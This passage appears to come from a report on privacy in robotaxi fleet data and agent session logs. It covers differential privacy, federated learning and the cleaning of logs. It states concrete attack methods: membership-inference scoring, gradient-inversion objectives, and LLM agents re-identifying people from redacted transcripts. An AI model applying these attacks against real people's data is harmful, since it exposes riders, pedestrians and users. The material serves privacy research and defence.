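Google's trip data led to a dispute over what its epsilon covered. The original paper gave an epsilon of 0.66 without stating the unit it applied to, which could have led readers to think it covered everything about a user. Google's researchers published a clarification after other researchers pointed this out. Someone who only travelled to work and back would have two protected journeys a week, for a total epsilon of 66 over 50 weeks.

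For OnTheMap, the trip data and the census, the guarantee has a second parameter, delta (δ), which allows it to fail in rare cases. In an extreme example from Near and Darais, a method that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record can still satisfy the definition if delta is greater than one divided by the number of people. OnTheMap's delta is 0.00001, which would allow this in any dataset of more than 100,000 people. Nothing suggests that OnTheMap works this way, but its two parameters alone don't rule it out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies its analysis to the 2020 census, warns that people often misinterpret delta.

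In the census, every group in a table gets the same amount of noise, so small groups have much larger errors relative to their size. Near and Darais demonstrate this with population counts by race in one Massachusetts census district. With an epsilon of 1, the margin of error for American Indians was larger than their whole population there, and the noise could have reduced the count to zero. The Census Bureau used a larger epsilon for the official figures and processed them further to make them more useful. It has also published some of the noisy counts from before that processing.

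A fleet operator would have the same difficulty finding out whether its cars brake too late for wheelchair users. If wheelchair users are involved in 1% of hard stops, the average junction has 0.36 such stops in 90 days, far too few to map. The whole city has 360, so the operator can publish a reliable total but can't show which junctions are the problem.

A company that lets its analysts ask their own questions has to limit how many they ask, since every answer uses up some of the total epsilon. Uber has developed such a system for queries to its databases, but the only one on Desfontaines's list is LinkedIn's tool for marketers. It answers each question with an epsilon of 0.15 and caps each analyst's total epsilon at 34.9 a month. Repeating a question on the same day returns the same answer, so an analyst can't average the noise away.

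### Vehicle data

Desfontaines's list includes no carmaker or robotaxi operator. The closest entry outside the big technology companies is a dashboard by the data company Spectus about people's movements during Hurricane Irma. Spectus reported a total epsilon of 10 but did not state the privacy unit.

Taxi records have been used mainly for demonstrations. Slides by the privacy company Tumult Labs (2021) compare New York pickups by taxi zone before and after adding noise, with an epsilon of 1. The data has 3.17 million records, so if the unit of protection is one trip, the noise would be too small to see in most zones. DrivenData hosted a competition with a harder task, in which contestants had to create artificial records of Chicago taxi rides while protecting people who contributed a whole sequence of events.

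*The Harsh Truth*, a 2026 map of harsh driving in Milan, reports that the telematics company UnipolTech removed identifiers and combined the records by street segment before releasing them. This aggregation is a sensible safeguard for busy streets, but it sets no limit on what someone could learn about a driver who is often the only one on a quiet street.

*AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria et al., 2025) describes a project by the car supplier Continental and several research institutes. They built a demonstrator that adds noise to a car's position before an app uses it to find nearby restaurants or petrol stations. The driver can see both the real position and the one the app receives. The project also considered silent testing, in which new driving software runs in customers' cars without controlling them. Silent testing is much closer to fleet learning, but the demonstrator did not test it.

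Adding noise in the car means that drivers don't have to trust the operator, but it makes the statistics much less accurate. If each of the example fleet's 2,000 cars added its own noise to its count for every junction, with an epsilon of 1 and one trip as the unit of privacy, the noise in each junction's total would have a standard deviation of 63. The standard deviation is only 1.4 when the operator adds noise once, to the total. Even if each car reported only once every 90 days, an average of 36 events would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

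Nelson and Olovsson (2017), in *Introducing Differential Privacy to the Automotive Domain*, explain why the industry finds even the more accurate version difficult. They point out that a car produces about 7,700 signals, many of them continuously. A guarantee for the driver or the car has to cover all of them, and the total epsilon never resets. They conclude that a company can't run more than one useful analysis with this level of protection, and recommend protecting single events instead.

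That is too pessimistic for simple counts, as the 90-day braking map with three events per rider shows, but they are right about the long run. If the operator publishes four such maps a year, a regular rider's total epsilon reaches 4 after one year and 40 after ten, not counting anything else the operator publishes. Protecting single events avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee. Nelson and Olovsson acknowledge that it is unclear what a driver gains if a company hides, for example, only the moment the battery reached a certain temperature.

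Averages are harder to protect than counts because one extreme reading can change them a lot. Suppose the operator publishes the average deceleration of 36 hard stops at a junction, with one stop as the unit of privacy and an epsilon of 1. If the sensor can record up to 100 metres per second squared, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 3.9, nearly as large as a typical hard stop of 5. Nelson and Olovsson suggest leaving out readings beyond a fixed range. A maximum of 10 reduces the noise to 0.39 but may exclude the readings from collisions.

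Nelson and Olovsson also suggest ways to answer more questions with a limited epsilon. A company can track the epsilon used for each car separately, so that a question about one model doesn't use up the epsilon of the others, or it can put each question to a random sample of cars. It can also ask how many engines ran outside their specification instead of which ones did. The count tells engineers whether a fault is common, but they still have to find a faulty car to repair it. For detailed tests on a few vehicles, Nelson and Olovsson advise companies to use their own cars without differential privacy.

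### Checking a company's claim

NIST published the final version of its guidance in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. In NIST's announcement, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness. The car industry has no common terms for this choice, and Pape and colleagues found no easy way to specify a low, medium or high level of noise.

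A public registry now lets companies compare their choices with those of others. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced it, and NIST has proposed to host it. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) report that it had more than 30 entries by December 2025. They note that engineers already treat the few published figures as benchmarks, and hope the registry will encourage companies to improve their protection. It could also weaken protection if an operator copies an epsilon of 10 from the registry without checking the unit.

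An operator that publishes a map of its fleet's braking should also publish epsilon and any delta, the privacy unit, the maximum number of events per rider, and how often it will release new figures about the same people. Readers can then work out the total privacy loss over a year. If the operator says only that it uses differential privacy, or gives an epsilon without a unit, nobody outside the company can tell what the map protects.

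The guarantee covers only the published map. The operator still has the clips and trip records used to make it, and Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data would nullify the protection.

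## Training models on logs without storing people in them

An operator can reduce the damage from a leak by deleting event clips after training its models on them. But a trained model may retain details from the clips, including details about the people in them. Federated learning keeps the raw logs in the cars and sends the operator only model updates. Differentially private training limits how much the model can learn from any one car, person or event, including the events engineers most want it to learn from.

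### How a model reveals its training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Much of the improvement comes from learning general patterns, such as how pedestrians slow down before a kerb. But a model can also reduce its errors by storing details of particular examples, which researchers call memorisation. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Memorisation begins early in training and also occurs in models that don't overfit, so an operator can't rule it out by testing the model on new clips.

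Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data. In *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google team gave language models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million training passages and checked whether they produced the next 50. It found some memorisation in every Gemma model it tested that was trained without differential privacy. A model that generates video might similarly reproduce a face or a shopfront. Blurring faces before training prevents the model from reproducing those that the blurring software detects.

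Membership inference, which can reveal whether a published count includes someone, also works on models. The attacker usually checks whether the model makes smaller errors on a record than it would if the record were not in its training data. The attacker needs a copy of the record, so the attack reveals less than extraction does. Someone who already had the 08:14 clip would learn only that the operator had trained on it, though that could still matter if the operator had promised not to.

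### Synthetic traces

An operator can train a generator on real traces and share the synthetic traces it produces instead. Bouras and colleagues found that only a few developers of such generators had tested them for privacy, and none had tried membership inference. So Bouras and colleagues attacked four generators themselves, with full access to each model's parameters.

Two were generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates traces and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. If the discriminator has memorised its training traces, it will assign them a higher probability of being real than other traces. The attack therefore scores a trace x by log(D(x)/(1 − D(x))), where D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real.

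The other two were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from real traces and then generate new ones from pure noise. Against these models, the attack adds noise to a trace at 50 randomly chosen levels and measures how well the model predicts that noise. An unusually small error suggests the trace was in the training data.

| Generator | Type | Training data | Traces tested: in training / not | AUC |
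|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-TrajGAN | Adversarial | Weekly Foursquare check-ins, New York | 2,052 / 1,027 | 0.503 |
| MoveSim | Adversarial | GeoLife traces | 7,000 / 2,500 | 0.700 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | DiDi taxi trips, Chengdu | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.501 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | DiDi taxi trips, Chengdu | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.495 |

AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training trace than to a random trace outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. MoveSim clearly leaked, while the attacks on the other three did no better than guessing.

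The result for MoveSim shows that synthetic traces aren't automatically private. The other three results are weaker evidence of safety, because Bouras and colleagues tried only one kind of attack on each model. AUC is also an average, so it could hide a few traces that the model had memorised. The experiment also doesn't show whether MoveSim's design or its data caused the leak, since no other model was trained on GeoLife.

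Differential privacy can limit such leaks, but only if developers apply it correctly. Bouras and colleagues cite an earlier review that found flawed proofs in some trace generators. Other generators protect each location separately, which worked poorly on the Nagoya phone data.

### Robot policies and driving models

The attacks work much better on robot models. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They fine-tuned each model on half of the demonstrations in four sets of simulated tasks and kept the other half for comparison.

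For single moments, the attacker compared the model's movement with the one in the recorded demonstration. This gave an average AUC of 0.92 for the model OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-fast. With OpenVLA, the attacker could identify 70% of the training moments while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

An attacker could tell whether a whole demonstration was in OpenVLA's training data without having the recorded movements, by feeding the model the images and instruction and measuring how smoothly the robot moved. Movements were smoother on demonstrations from the training data, and the attack's AUC was 0.999. On π0-fast, the same measure averaged an AUC of only 0.61, although comparing the robot's movements with the recorded ones still worked well.

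These models had far more opportunity to memorise their training data than a fleet's model would. On one set of tasks, training drew 3.2 million examples from only 216 demonstrations. The example fleet saves 146,000 clips a year, and a model trained a few times on each clip should memorise less. The results are more worrying for a household robot that a company fine-tunes on a few hundred recordings from one home.

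Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem. The attack's AUC against OpenVLA reached 0.80 after 1,000 training steps, when the model succeeded at 60% of tasks, and about 0.92 by the time the model succeeded at 70%. The best defence that Peng and colleagues tried was switching off random parts of the network while the robot was working, which lowered the AUC to 0.72 and left the success rate at 67%. Adding noise to the robot's movements or rounding them protected the data only by making the robot much worse at its tasks.

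Nobody appears to have published a membership inference or extraction test of a driving model in commercial use, including the motion predictors that forecast where other road users will go and the world models that generate simulated driving scenes. World models most need testing because they produce images. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that one of them, GAIA-2, learned from about 25 million video sequences recorded in three countries. With that much data, the model is less likely to have memorised any given clip, but nobody outside the company that developed it can tell which clips it did memorise.

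### Federated learning

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own logs. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with a cloud server and many vehicles. One round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to a selection of cars.
2. Each car trains its copy for several steps on the clips it has saved.
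3. Each car sends back its new parameters, or just the difference from the old ones, which is called an update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

The server then starts another round with a different selection. In the example fleet, the 400 clips saved each day come from about 360 cars, so 500 cars have a new clip after about a day and a half.

Because the clip never leaves the car, a contractor can't leak it and a labeller can't watch it, but neither can an engineer. To train on the 08:14 stop, the car's software has to generate its own label for what the car should have done, perhaps by using later images to label earlier ones. This suits routine prediction tasks better than investigating a new kind of failure. The car also has to store the clip until training finishes, and a thief or a court could still get it from the car.

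### What an update reveals

A model update can reveal the data used to compute it. For example, a single unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, called the bias. The gradient measures how a small change to each parameter would change the error. The gradient for each weight is an error signal times that weight's input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the error signal is 0.2, the gradients are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Anyone who sees these gradients can recover the inputs by dividing the first two by the third.

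With many examples in a batch, the car sends an average, and simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead start with a random image, calculate the gradient it would produce, and keep changing the image until that gradient matches the real one. This is gradient inversion. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write it as

minimise over x: D(∇L(x\*), ∇L(x)) + λω(x)

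where x\* is the private image, x is the attacker's guess, L is the model's error, ∇ is the gradient, D measures the distance between the two gradients, and λω(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural.

Under simplifying assumptions, Guo and colleagues show that the limit on the attacker's error grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels, so quadrupling either one doubles the limit. In their experiments, the attack was also less effective when clients trained for several steps before sending an update. A 30-second clip contains 300 frames per camera at ten frames a second, so a car that trains on all of them for several steps is a difficult target.

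Stronger versions of the attack need a pretrained image generator or a dishonest server. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that an attacker can limit the search to images that a pretrained generator can produce. This makes the search much easier, but according to Guo and colleagues the result may be a realistic picture of the wrong person. A dishonest server can also alter the model so that the updates expose their inputs. Guo and colleagues consider this impractical because clients can check the model for changes. That defence fails in a robotaxi fleet, where one company owns the cars, writes their software and runs the server.

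Attacks on driving policies are also difficult because a reconstruction can match the gradient and still be physically impossible, for instance if the car's next position doesn't follow from its speed (*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). But researchers keep extending gradient inversion. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, attacks that combine several rounds, and attacks that recover text. Text recovery would matter for a company training on its users' agent sessions.

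Secure aggregation protects individual updates by letting the server see only their total. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two cars have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. The server learns nothing from either number alone, but they add up to 8, the total of the two updates. If 500 cars each send an update trained on one clip, an attacker would have to separate 150,000 frames per camera position.

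Secure aggregation protects a car's update only if an attacker cannot isolate it. *Images in Motion* (2025) warns that information about who took part in each round could help an attacker to separate the updates. An operator could also fill a round with simulated cars whose updates it already knows, then subtract those updates from the total. Secure aggregation also does not reduce memorisation, because it produces the same finished model as training without it.

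### Who has used federated learning

The most detailed account of production use is *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It reports that NVIDIA's system had been running for over a year and had produced a dozen driving models, most of them at least as good as models trained on one country's data. For example, a model trained only on US data could recognise a certain road sign, but the federated model could also read the numbers on it.

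However, NVIDIA's two clients are training systems in data centres rather than cars. NVIDIA mainly wanted to comply with laws against moving data between countries, and it still stores the raw recordings in the country where it made them. The server collects an update from only one client at a time, so it can read each one individually. NVIDIA mentions neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy.

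Training in the cars is at an earlier stage. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes a system in which each car sends only its improvements to the model. Zenseact, which develops driving software, and Volvo Cars have worked on it using their development fleet. The Swedish innovation agency's entry for the project, Vinnova's *Federated Fleet Learning*, dates it from January 2023 to June 2026. Toyota and the software company FedML produced a proof of concept for predicting electric cars' range, published as AECC's *Distributed Battery Electric Vehicle (BEV) Range Estimation via Personalized Federated Learning*. Pape and colleagues combined federated learning with noise and encryption to classify drivers for insurance.

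Solooki, in *From Pilot to Production*, says that most federated learning projects in transport are still pilots and rarely reach fleet-wide production. He works for a company that sells federated learning systems, so he has an interest in presenting this as a problem to solve, but the published examples support his claim.

### One round with 500 vehicles

Differentially private training limits what the finished model can reveal, with or without federated learning. In a federated version, the system shrinks any update that is too large, adds random noise to the total of the updates, and then takes the average.

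Think of an update as an arrow with one coordinate for each parameter. Its length, or norm, measures how much the car wants to change the model. The operator sets a maximum length C, the clipping norm, and shortens any longer update to C without changing its direction. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the total, where σ is the noise multiplier. For n cars with updates Δ₁ to Δₙ, the change to the model is:

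(1/n) × [clip(Δ₁) + … + clip(Δₙ) + noise]

Suppose 500 cars take part, with C = 1 and σ = 1. The noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 1/500 = 0.002, and one car's contribution to the average has a length of at most 0.002. So even along the direction in which that car would change the model, the noise is typically as large as the most the car can contribute.

An attacker who knew every other car's update would therefore find it hard to tell whether this car took part. If the chances were even beforehand, the attacker's best guess after the round would be right 69% of the time. With a delta of 0.00001, the round has an epsilon of about 4.4, not counting any extra protection from choosing the cars at random. If the car took part in ten such rounds, its total epsilon would be about 18.

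The same limit applies to what the model can learn from one car. Suppose a car meets something the model has never seen, such as a pedestrian chasing a runaway pram across a junction. The model's prediction is badly wrong, so the car's update is large, perhaps 20 units long. Clipping shortens it to 1, discarding 95% of it, but doesn't change an update of length 0.5 from a car that had an ordinary day. The clipped update from the car that saw the pram can at most equal the noise, whereas the combined contribution of all 500 cars can be 500 times the noise if they push the model in the same direction.

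As with the map of fatal collisions, giving the event more weight doesn't help, because clipping removes the extra weight and a higher clipping norm raises the noise by the same proportion.

Using the vehicle as the unit of privacy also suits robotaxis poorly. Clipping each vehicle's contribution protects the household that owns a private car, but a robotaxi commuter who appears in five recordings a year is probably in five different cars, and each car's contribution is clipped separately. An operator that trains on its own servers can instead group recordings by rider code and clip each rider's total contribution. As with the braking map, this doesn't work for pedestrians, because they have no code to group by.

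### Learning from rare events anyway

If ten of the 500 cars met a pedestrian chasing something into the road, and their updates pointed the same way, their combined contribution could be ten times the noise. The model could then learn about this type of event while the privacy guarantee hid each instance. A carmaker with millions of cars would have many more such cases than a fleet of 2,000.

However, a model trained with differential privacy may need to see a fact many times to learn it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on invented facts in 15 passes over the data. Without added noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At an epsilon of 30, which is already a very weak privacy guarantee, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each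 pass, or 900 times in all. At 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. They tested only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough, and a driving model's would be different.

Another option is to train the model on public data first and use private training only for the fleet's own logs. The model then learns what people and prams look like from the public data and has less to learn from the logs. In the same experiment, a GPT-2 with no earlier training learned nothing at any epsilon up to 108.

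Even with pretraining, the benefit of the private data can disappear. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that it had not seen before, then checked the articles it wrote on those subjects. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its statements were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, the latter being lower than before fine-tuning.

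Public data also contains information about people. The VaultGemma paper warns that private fine-tuning does not protect people whose details the model memorised during pretraining. The same applies to passers-by in public street video used for pretraining.

The most practical option for a single serious event is to rebuild it in simulation. An engineer can watch the pram clip, note the speeds, distances and timing, and create a thousand variations with an invented pedestrian at an invented junction. The car can then learn from an event that happened only once. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the people in the original clip, because the simulated scene is still based on that clip, so their protection depends on how much the engineer changes.

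That protection is weaker if software rebuilds the scene directly from the recording. *ZYT-World* (2026) reconstructed recorded scenes in three dimensions and rendered them from a different path to make nearly a million pairs of training examples for a driving world model. The aim was to make a real place look the same whenever the simulated car returned to it. This consistency is useful for testing, but it also keeps the junction, the shopfront and possibly the pedestrian's coat recognisable.

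### The cost in large models

The best measurements of how much private training reduces a model's performance come from language models. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy from the start, at an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, released in 2019.

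| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team concluded that private training produces models about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe. But the test that found memorisation in the other Gemma models found none in VaultGemma.

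Ramesh and colleagues also found that about 40% of VaultGemma's statements on scientific topics were correct, compared with 50% for Gemma 3 1B and 39% for GPT-2, which predates the articles they used to check the statements. The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Similarly, a driving model would still have to steer during a rare event that it hadn't learned about.

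VaultGemma's guarantee also covers each copy of a document separately, although its training data could include the same document up to seven times. A repeated document therefore has less protection than the epsilon indicates, and a person who appears in many documents has even less.

Private training would be harder for a robotaxi fleet than it was for Google, because the fleet's batches would be smaller and noise matters more in a small batch. *VaultGemma* used about 518,000 sequences in each training step and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The noise in the average was about 0.0000012 times the clipping norm, compared with 0.002 times in the example fleet's round of 500 cars. Model size is less of an obstacle. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

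### Deleting a log after training

If the rider in the 08:14 clip asks the operator to delete it, deleting the file doesn't change a model already trained on it. The sure way to remove the clip's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. An operator that does this every three months could leave out all the clips people had asked it to delete since the previous retraining. But if each new version starts from the parameters of the old one, the clip's influence may carry over. The operator also has to find any labels, test scenes and simulations made from the clip, and replace the old model in every car.

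De-identification can make this harder. If the operator has removed the rider code, place and time from its training clips, it may be unable to tell which clip the rider means. It could keep a separate list linking riders to clips, but then the clips would remain pseudonymised.

In federated learning, the server never had the clip, so it can't leave the clip out and retrain by itself. It would have to repeat the old rounds with all the other cars, and they would need to have kept their old logs, even though the system was meant to avoid keeping them.

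Other methods adjust a trained model to undo the effect of one record without retraining it from scratch. An operator can use membership inference to check the result. If the attack still detects the record, the adjustment has failed. A negative result doesn't prove that the adjustment worked, because a better attack might still detect the record.

Retraining a model without deleted data makes less difference if the model was trained with differential privacy, because it is already close to what it would have been without the protected data. How close depends on the unit the guarantee protects. If epsilon is 2 for each vehicle, a rider whose clips came from five vehicles has an epsilon of up to 10, which is too weak to substitute for deletion.

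## Cleaning the session logs of software agents

A software agent's session log is mostly text: the user's instructions, the agent's steps, the files it read and the results of its commands. Existing software can remove most names and passwords from the log. But the description of the task can also identify the user, and an agent can't learn much from a log without that description.

### How a session becomes training data

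A coding session usually leaves evidence of how well it went. The tests pass or fail, and the user keeps the agent's change, undoes it or asks again. An office agent may draft an email that the user sends unedited or rewrites, and a browsing agent may complete a booking or give up. The operator can turn this evidence into a score and train the model to imitate high-scoring sessions, or use reinforcement learning to make the steps in those sessions more likely and the steps in low-scoring ones less likely. The score reveals almost nothing about the user, but training also requires the text that led to it.

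Failed sessions are often the most useful to learn from, like a vehicle's clip of a hard stop. They may also reveal more private information, because a user may paste in an error report or a customer's record to help an agent that is stuck.

Users have some control over whether their data is used for training. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out, according to a December 2025 article quoted in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. For a 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumer users who had opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Unlike an opt-in system, an opt-out system includes everyone who never opens the settings.

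Ending a log's use in training does not delete the log. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

### One session, cleaned in six passes

Suppose a developer named Ana Novak volunteers for a mountain rescue team. The team's call-out program reaches volunteers by pager because phone reception in their valley is poor. It sometimes sends the same message twice, so Novak asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent finds that the program resends a message when it gets no confirmation, and these pagers never send one. The agent changes four lines and the tests pass. Novak mentions that she is presenting the program at a conference in Graz in May.

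| Pass | In the original log | After the pass | What still points to Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | Her name and email address; a volunteer's name and phone number in a test file | PERSON_1, EMAIL_1 and so on | Her username, in every file path |
| Keys and passwords | The key to the team's account with a paging company | KEY_1 | The file paths |
| File paths | /home/anovak/petrel-pager/send.py | /project/send.py | The project's name, in error messages |
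| Project names | petrel-pager | PROJECT_1 | Her code, if the program is public, and her wording |
| Writing style | "pls dont touch the scheduler, its held together w tape" | "Please do not change the scheduler." | The pagers, the rescue team and the talk |
| The task | Pager call-outs for mountain rescue; a talk in Graz in May | Duplicate messages in a notification program | Possibly the four changed lines |

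The operator knows Novak's name and email address from her account, so it can search the logs for exact matches. The volunteer has probably never used the agent, and the operator doesn't know the volunteer's name, so software has to recognise it as a name.

The key gives access to the team's account and also identifies the team, because the paging company can look up whose key it is. Removing the key from the log doesn't undo the exposure, so Novak should also replace it.

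Placeholders need to stay the same within a session. If a file's path has one placeholder when the agent opens it and another in the resulting error, the log no longer makes sense. The operator should assign new placeholders for Novak's next session, because reusing the old ones would link her sessions, as a fixed rider code links trips.

Rewriting her instructions hides her typing habits, but it also removes examples an agent needs to learn to understand people who type like that. Generalising the task removes even more useful information. Without the pagers, a model can't learn why the program sent each message twice, and the four-line fix looks arbitrary. If the program is public, a code search for those lines might still find the program.

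### What redaction software misses

A redaction tool's recall is the share of personal details it finds. As with faces in video, even a small miss rate adds up over many details. In a log with 20 names, a tool with 99% recall has an 18% chance of missing at least one.

Language models can remove details that have no fixed format, but they often miss some. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested small models by having them summarise 100 invented medical chats, with instructions to omit personal information. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 included the person's age in 22% of the summaries and the disease in 49%. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 44% and 73%. The instructions mentioned names, locations and phone numbers but not ages or diseases, which partly explains the failure.

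In a similar test with 100 coding requests, an access key survived in 56 summaries. Each request asked the agent to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the key more likely to survive. Many keys have a recognisable format, so an operator should search for those patterns before relying on a language model.

### Identifying people from what remains

The best evidence from real people comes from interviews about how they use AI at work. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted transcripts of interviews conducted by an AI, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) identified 24 scientists who had discussed published work, then used AI agents with web search to look for that work. The agents found it in six cases. Some of the works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt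 cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. They had to check the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain. Two later studies covered all 1,250 transcripts. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified matches for 43 people, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found evidence of identity in 53 transcripts, or about 4%, compared with about a quarter of the scientists who described published work. Novak's conference talk would put her in the more exposed group.

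Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li reported the problem to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be personally attributed to them. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share participants' data with outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices they make during the session.

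Lermen and colleagues also ran a larger test on people whose identities they knew, 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised the users' posts and removed direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. The agents that Thees and colleagues ran on location traces named 18 of 43. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the forum users were easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym, because someone who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to stay anonymous.

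Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, to compare ways of cleaning text. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people. Even without web search, three models named 15% to 28% from what they had memorised in training. The models also rated their confidence in each name. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names. An attacker with thousands of logs could therefore discard the low-confidence names.

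Wen and Li then cleaned 143 transcripts that at least one model had already identified, and let 12 model set-ups try again.

| Cleaning method | Characters changed | People named, average of 12 set-ups | People named by the best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names with Microsoft's Presidio tool | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
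| Deleting phrases chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking names did little because a job, a project and a time period can together identify someone. False details worked better, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details are also a poor choice for coding logs. If Novak's pagers were changed to text messages, which can confirm delivery, the agent would learn a false explanation of the fault.

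The percentages show how well cleaning protects people who are already exposed, not how many users an attacker could name. The tests also used interviews and forum posts rather than session logs. A request to sort a spreadsheet may reveal almost nothing about the user, but a session on public code may be easier to trace than an interview. An operator can measure how many of its own users could be named by having an agent try to identify them from the cleaned sessions. Because the operator knows who the users are, it can check the agent's answers and discard the sessions whose users were named. It should be careful about letting the agent search the web, since the searches would send users' details to a search company.

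### Publishing summaries instead of sessions

An operator can also keep the text to itself and share only summaries. In Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, a language model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user is working on. Software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A language model then writes a short description of each remaining cluster.

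In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received counts and descriptions of clusters of conversations, but no conversations. Anthropic's staff read every description first, and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the results, and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some distinctive wording. Novak's program would be much harder to find this way, since a cluster needs many users and her program has one developer.

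The researchers could not check the descriptions against the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch. For instance, if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where everything went well. An engineer who asked what went wrong in each coding session would get an exaggerated list of faults.

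Clio gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal information could survive several stages if their safeguards fail together. Annamalai and colleagues tested this risk on a local copy of Clio, with invented medical chats mixed into about 1,000 public ones. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attack recovered up to 65% of the targets' diagnoses and was nearly always right when it gave one. With Claude models, it recovered 17%. Clio's design also includes a model that checks the descriptions for privacy, but in a further test this model passed all 163 descriptions that revealed a diagnosis.

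Larger datasets gave better protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms recovered 26% of diagnoses from the Claude version when the dataset had 1,000 chats, but only 2% when it had 100,000.

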